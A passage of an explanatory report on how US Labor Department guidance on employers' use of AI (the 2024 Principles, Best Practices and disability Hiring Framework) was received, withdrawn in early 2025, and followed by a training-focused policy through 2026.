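Kelley and colleagues were more critical, writing that PEAT relied heavily on outside audits even though no agreed standards existed for auditing AI, "much less for disability discrimination". As with the Best Practices, the lack of standards limits what a favorable audit could prove, which also weakens the Fisher Phillips view. Kelley and colleagues also criticized PEAT for referring employers to civil rights standards that advocates had written as a policy document and model legislation, not as practical guidance.

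Proskauer noted that some of PEAT's recommendations, such as telling applicants about AI and regularly evaluating its effects, also appeared in state and local laws or bills. An employer could use the Framework to prepare for rules that, unlike the Framework, carry penalties.

It is unclear how many employers used the Framework. Zero Project reports that more than 54,000 users visited PEAT's AI resources between 2023 and mid-2024, before the Framework came out. By October 2026, PEAT, which ODEP still funds, was promising new tools for its "next phase" on a home page that did not mention the Framework.

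## Reception, withdrawal and what followed, 2024 to 2026

The White House announced on 16 May 2024, the day the Department published the Principles, that Microsoft and the job-search company Indeed had committed to them. It invited other technology companies to follow, but none is known to have done so before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 eight months later.

The two companies promised to adopt the Principles "as appropriate to their workplace", which, read literally, covers how they treat their own staff. Both also sell software to other employers, and the Department had written the Principles partly for developers, but it is unclear whether the promise extended to those products. Bloomberg Government's *Humans Should Oversee AI at Work, White House Tells Employers* (2024) reported the commitments but gave no details of what the companies would do. Neither company is known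 to have published an account of any resulting changes.

### Reception in 2024

Guests responded favorably when the Department launched the Best Practices at an online event on 16 October. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, called them "an important new tool" for showing employers the value of engaging their workers, according to the Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary Su unveils Artificial Intelligence Best Practices to improve job quality*. Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, said they built on her organization's own guidelines. Amy Pannoni, a deputy general counsel at Microsoft, said worker perspectives were already "part of our company approach" and of its partnership with the AFL-CIO. This suggests that Microsoft saw the Principles as consistent with its existing practice.

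David Miller, of a healthcare workers' union, said that patients, workers, providers and payors should share fairly in the gains from AI. The Best Practices are weakest on sharing those gains, and the Department did not report whether Miller thought they went far enough. The Department chose all of these quotations for its own press release, so they are poor evidence of what most unions thought.

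There is no known response from a national business association, though one may exist. Employers' views come mainly from law firms that represent them. These lawyers agreed that the Principles were not binding but expected them to have some effect. Kelley and colleagues found them "in some cases considerably weaker" than earlier federal guidance, such as the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They also warned that the National Labor Relations Board might rely on the principle about worker input when issuing complaints against employers.

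Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green similarly predicted in National Law Review's *An Oxymoron or a Road Map?* that the Department would probably consider the Principles when it investigated complaints about AI, and that unions would bring them up in bargaining. In December 2024, K&L Gates' *The DOL Publishes Best Practices That Employers Can Follow* presented the advice as a way to "decrease the legal risks" of using AI in employment decisions, a phrase from its full title. No regulator is known to have used the Principles against an employer, but the Best Practices had been out for only three months when the executive order behind them was revoked.

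There is almost as little evidence that federal agencies acted on the Principles. The best example is from the Department itself. Its *DOL AI Compliance Plan*, the 2024 plan for the AI it uses internally, links to the Principles. The link shows that officials thought the Principles were relevant to their own work, but not that any system changed as a result. No agency is known to have made the Principles a condition of federal funding, although the White House had said agencies were starting to do so.

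The Hiring Framework attracted some interest from large employers. NILG (2024), a group of federal contractors, held a webinar on it that November. The Department's disability office gave a welcome, and the hosts came from Eli Lilly and PepsiCo. Neither company is known to have adopted the framework's ten focus areas.

### How the documents came down

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. This ended the instruction to write the Principles but did not withdraw them, since a department can keep offering voluntary advice without an executive order.

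The White House ordered a review of such documents on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5 required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" a new policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate", or propose doing so.

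On Tuesday 28 January, Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, reported for the legal news service Law360 that the Department of Labor had withdrawn the 17-page Best Practices the week before, following the order that Trump signed on Thursday 23 January. If that sequence is right, the review of the document took three days at most. Neither the Department nor the White House is known to have found that it obstructed the new policy. Kelley, Wang and O'Brien (2025), in *New executive order issued on AI; Prior AI order revoked*, first published on 27 January, had predicted that agencies would probably do little about AI guidance until the review was complete. The Department had already acted by then, and the EEOC removed its own guidance that same day.

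Lawyers who looked at the Department's website over the next month gave different accounts of what was still there. On 31 January, K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025) reported that the Best Practices and the Hiring Framework were unavailable "in certain locations" where readers could previously find them. On 12 February, Mintz's *Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2025) described the Best Practices as still available, "at least for now". On 21 February, Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* listed them as removed.

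The most likely explanation is that the Department had published the text as both a web page and a PDF, and took down the page first. Anyone with the PDF's address could still have opened it, though it is unclear for how long. The ACLU of Massachusetts keeps a copy of the web page.

The Department took the Principles and the Best Practices off its website, but it is not known to have formally rescinded them by declaring that they no longer stand. None of the law firms that wrote about the removals in early 2025 mentioned such a declaration, and Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* called what had happened an "effective" rescission. The Department did something closer to a formal rescission with its bulletin on AI and wage law, which it now lists as withdrawn.

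The closest thing to an official statement is a line the Department added above its old press releases, including those for the Best Practices and the Hiring Framework. In it, the Department warns that, since 20 January 2025, some of the releases may be outdated or no longer match its policy. K&L Gates took this to mean that the Department considered the two documents possibly outdated. But the line is weak evidence of a decision about either document, because the wording is general and the date is that of the inauguration, three days before Trump ordered the review.

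The lack of a formal rescission makes little legal difference, because the Best Practices were voluntary. But without one, the Department never had to explain which of the 31 practices it objected to, or why.

Related guidance disappeared over the same weeks. The Department's guide for federal contractors was still online when K&L Gates checked on 31 January but was gone by the time Mintz wrote on 12 February. The EEOC removed its 2022 document on disability and hiring software, its 2023 document on AI and Title VII (the main federal law against job discrimination), and a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices that track workers.

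The EEOC went further than Executive Order 14179 required. The order called for a review of actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order of October 2023, but the EEOC had published two of these three documents before Biden's order. Work on the Hiring Framework also began before Biden's order.

PEAT itself continued to operate, and in October 2026 it was offering employers help with "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. It is unclear whether the Hiring Framework is still on its website.

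### Was the guidance a burden?

The White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet on 23 January, which K&L Gates quoted. The White House said Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". According to Ogletree Deakins, another law firm for employers, the White House also complained in the fact sheet of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Cullen attributed the "onerous" phrase to Executive Order 14179, but it does not appear there.

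The charge was against Biden's order as a whole, which did require developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests. It does not apply to the Best Practices, which the Department of Labor had labeled non-binding, so an employer could skip an independent audit it found too expensive.

A better argument for the charge is that the guidance could have put indirect pressure on employers. Seyfarth's lawyers had expected optional advice on AI to become an industry standard, which could make it risky to ignore. If agencies had attached the practices to federal grants, many employers would have had little choice but to follow them. Neither is known to have happened.

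Kelley and colleagues mentioned a different criticism, that Biden's government-wide approach to AI promoted "a pro-union agenda". This criticism fits the text better, because the Department made worker input its first principle and recommended bargaining over AI. But it is an objection to the content of the advice, and an employer without a union could ignore the part about bargaining.

If the Best Practices bound nobody, it is also hard for critics of the withdrawal to say what workers lost. Olga Akselrod of the ACLU told Law360 that removing the EEOC's guidance would "increase uncertainty and legal risk for employers and exacerbate existing harms to workers". Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the speed of the reversal "unprecedented". Scherer, who used to represent employers, said companies rely on informal guidance where courts have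 not yet ruled. Both arguments are stronger for the EEOC's documents, which explained what the law requires, than for the Best Practices, which mostly went beyond it.

Josh Boxerman of the National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, made an objection that applies more directly to the Department. He told The Guardian that the rollback "strips out consideration of civil rights, job quality and the impact on workers". He worried more about worse jobs replacing better ones than about robots replacing people, and cited productivity pressure in Amazon's warehouses and apps that undercut nurses' pay. Federal law barely covers job quality in this sense, so workers and unions lost the main federal text they could cite when the Best Practices were withdrawn. But The Guardian overstated their force when it called them "directives" to ensure that employers did not diminish job quality,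 because workers could not have enforced them.

Lawyers for employers mostly told clients to carry on as before. "Title VII already prevents the use of biased tools," David Walton of Fisher Phillips told Law360, adding that neither president's order had changed that. Joseph Lockinger of Cooley said the agencies had "largely just said" that existing laws apply to AI, which is true of the EEOC's documents but not of most of the Best Practices. Adam Forman of Epstein Becker Green recommended that employers keep consulting the withdrawn documents to comply with current law and prepare for new state laws.

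Employers' duties stayed the same, but enforcement changed. Lockinger expected federal agencies to open fewer investigations of their own. In April 2025 President Trump told them to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, according to Brightmine's *Trump's Executive Orders*, a guide for personnel departments. Complaints about AI hiring tools often take this form because few employers intend their tools to discriminate. Applicants can still sue, but those rejected by a tool may not know it exists, and they are much less able than federal investigators to find out how it treated everyone else.

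Some states have turned similar advice into law. Colorado's 2024 AI law requires employers to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year, tell people about them and let them appeal adverse decisions, according to Husch Blackwell. It was due to start on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it in 2025, and it is unclear in what form it now applies. A narrower Illinois law, with a start date of 1 January 2026, requires employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and bars them from using it in ways that discriminate. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Secretary of Commerce to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI laws conflict with his policy, Brightmine reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so employers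 have to comply with these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

### Skills and research instead of advice to employers

Executive Order 14179 also called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. Keith Sonderling, then deputy secretary of labor, praised it as a "worker-centric AI strategy". The Department of Labor had used similar language in 2024 to mean giving workers a say over AI, but the tasks it listed for itself in 2025 suggest that it now meant preparing them for AI. Those tasks were to make AI skills a priority in training programs, expand apprenticeships in the trades that build AI infrastructure, and set up a research hub to track AI's effects on jobs and wages.

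The plan also proposed funding rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs because of AI. This could help them more than the Best Practices, which came with no money for retraining. But none of the listed tasks concerns how employers use AI to monitor, assess or dismiss people.

The Department's later work has had a similar focus. In February 2026 it released an AI Literacy Framework, which describes the basic skills workers need, such as checking whether an AI system's output is accurate. In April it agreed to work with the National Science Foundation on AI literacy, training and labor market research, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOL, NSF Partner on AI-Ready Workforce Initiative*.

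HR Daily Advisor's *DOL's Workplace AI Strategy Follows Historical Approach to Technology* describes the Department as following its traditional sequence of training workers first and considering compliance rules later. It cites the retraining programs that followed factory automation in the 1950s and 1960s. It leaves out that the Department had already advised employers on how to use AI in 2024. Since the Department then removed that advice, its present emphasis on training looks more like a change of policy than an early stage of the traditional sequence.

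The research hub is the most likely place for any new advice to employers. GovCIO's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* reported in March 2026 that the hub would include "hiring guidance", without explaining whether this meant advice on using AI to choose applicants or on recruiting people with AI skills. The administration's page, *AI workforce hub*, instead describes it as an "R&D lab" that combines public and private data on jobs, skills and productivity. In late April a Department official said the hub would open in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). It is unclear whether it has opened since.

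There is no known replacement for the Best Practices. In May 2026 the Department of Labor's AI page listed only documents about its own use of AI. Kelley and colleagues predicted in early 2025 that the new administration would develop AI guidance through public notice and comment, but the Department is not known to have proposed any such guidance.

The Department still applies some of the withdrawn ideas to itself. According to Kuppa (2025), in *Department of Labor Compliance Plan*, its chief AI officer and officials responsible for civil rights, disability and privacy review each proposed AI system for risk. If the chief AI officer's staff helped to develop a system, the Department brings in an outside auditor. These steps resemble the assessments and independent audits that it recommended to employers in 2024, although the White House budget office requires agencies to manage such risks.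 Worker input is less prominent. Kuppa lists academic institutions, think tanks and nonprofits among the outside groups that the Department might consult, but not unions.

Sonderling, who issued that plan and is a former Republican member of the EEOC, now runs the Department. He became acting secretary in April 2026, when Lori Chavez-DeRemer left after allegations that she had abused her position, and the Senate confirmed him on 30 September by 47 votes to 41. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee that handled the nomination, said he was confident that Sonderling would "help workers navigate AI-driven changes in the workforce", according to Freking (2026), in *Senate approves Trump's pick to lead the Labor Department*. The Democratic objections that Freking reported were about overtime, unions and education grants, not AI.

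Sonderling has supported business-friendly regulation and programs that encourage employers to audit themselves, Tornone (2026) noted in *Trump taps acting Secretary Sonderling to lead DOL* when Trump nominated him. It is unclear whether he would extend such programs to AI. If he did, employers would check their own systems, whereas the Department had asked them in the Best Practices to hire independent auditors and report publicly on workers' rights and safety.
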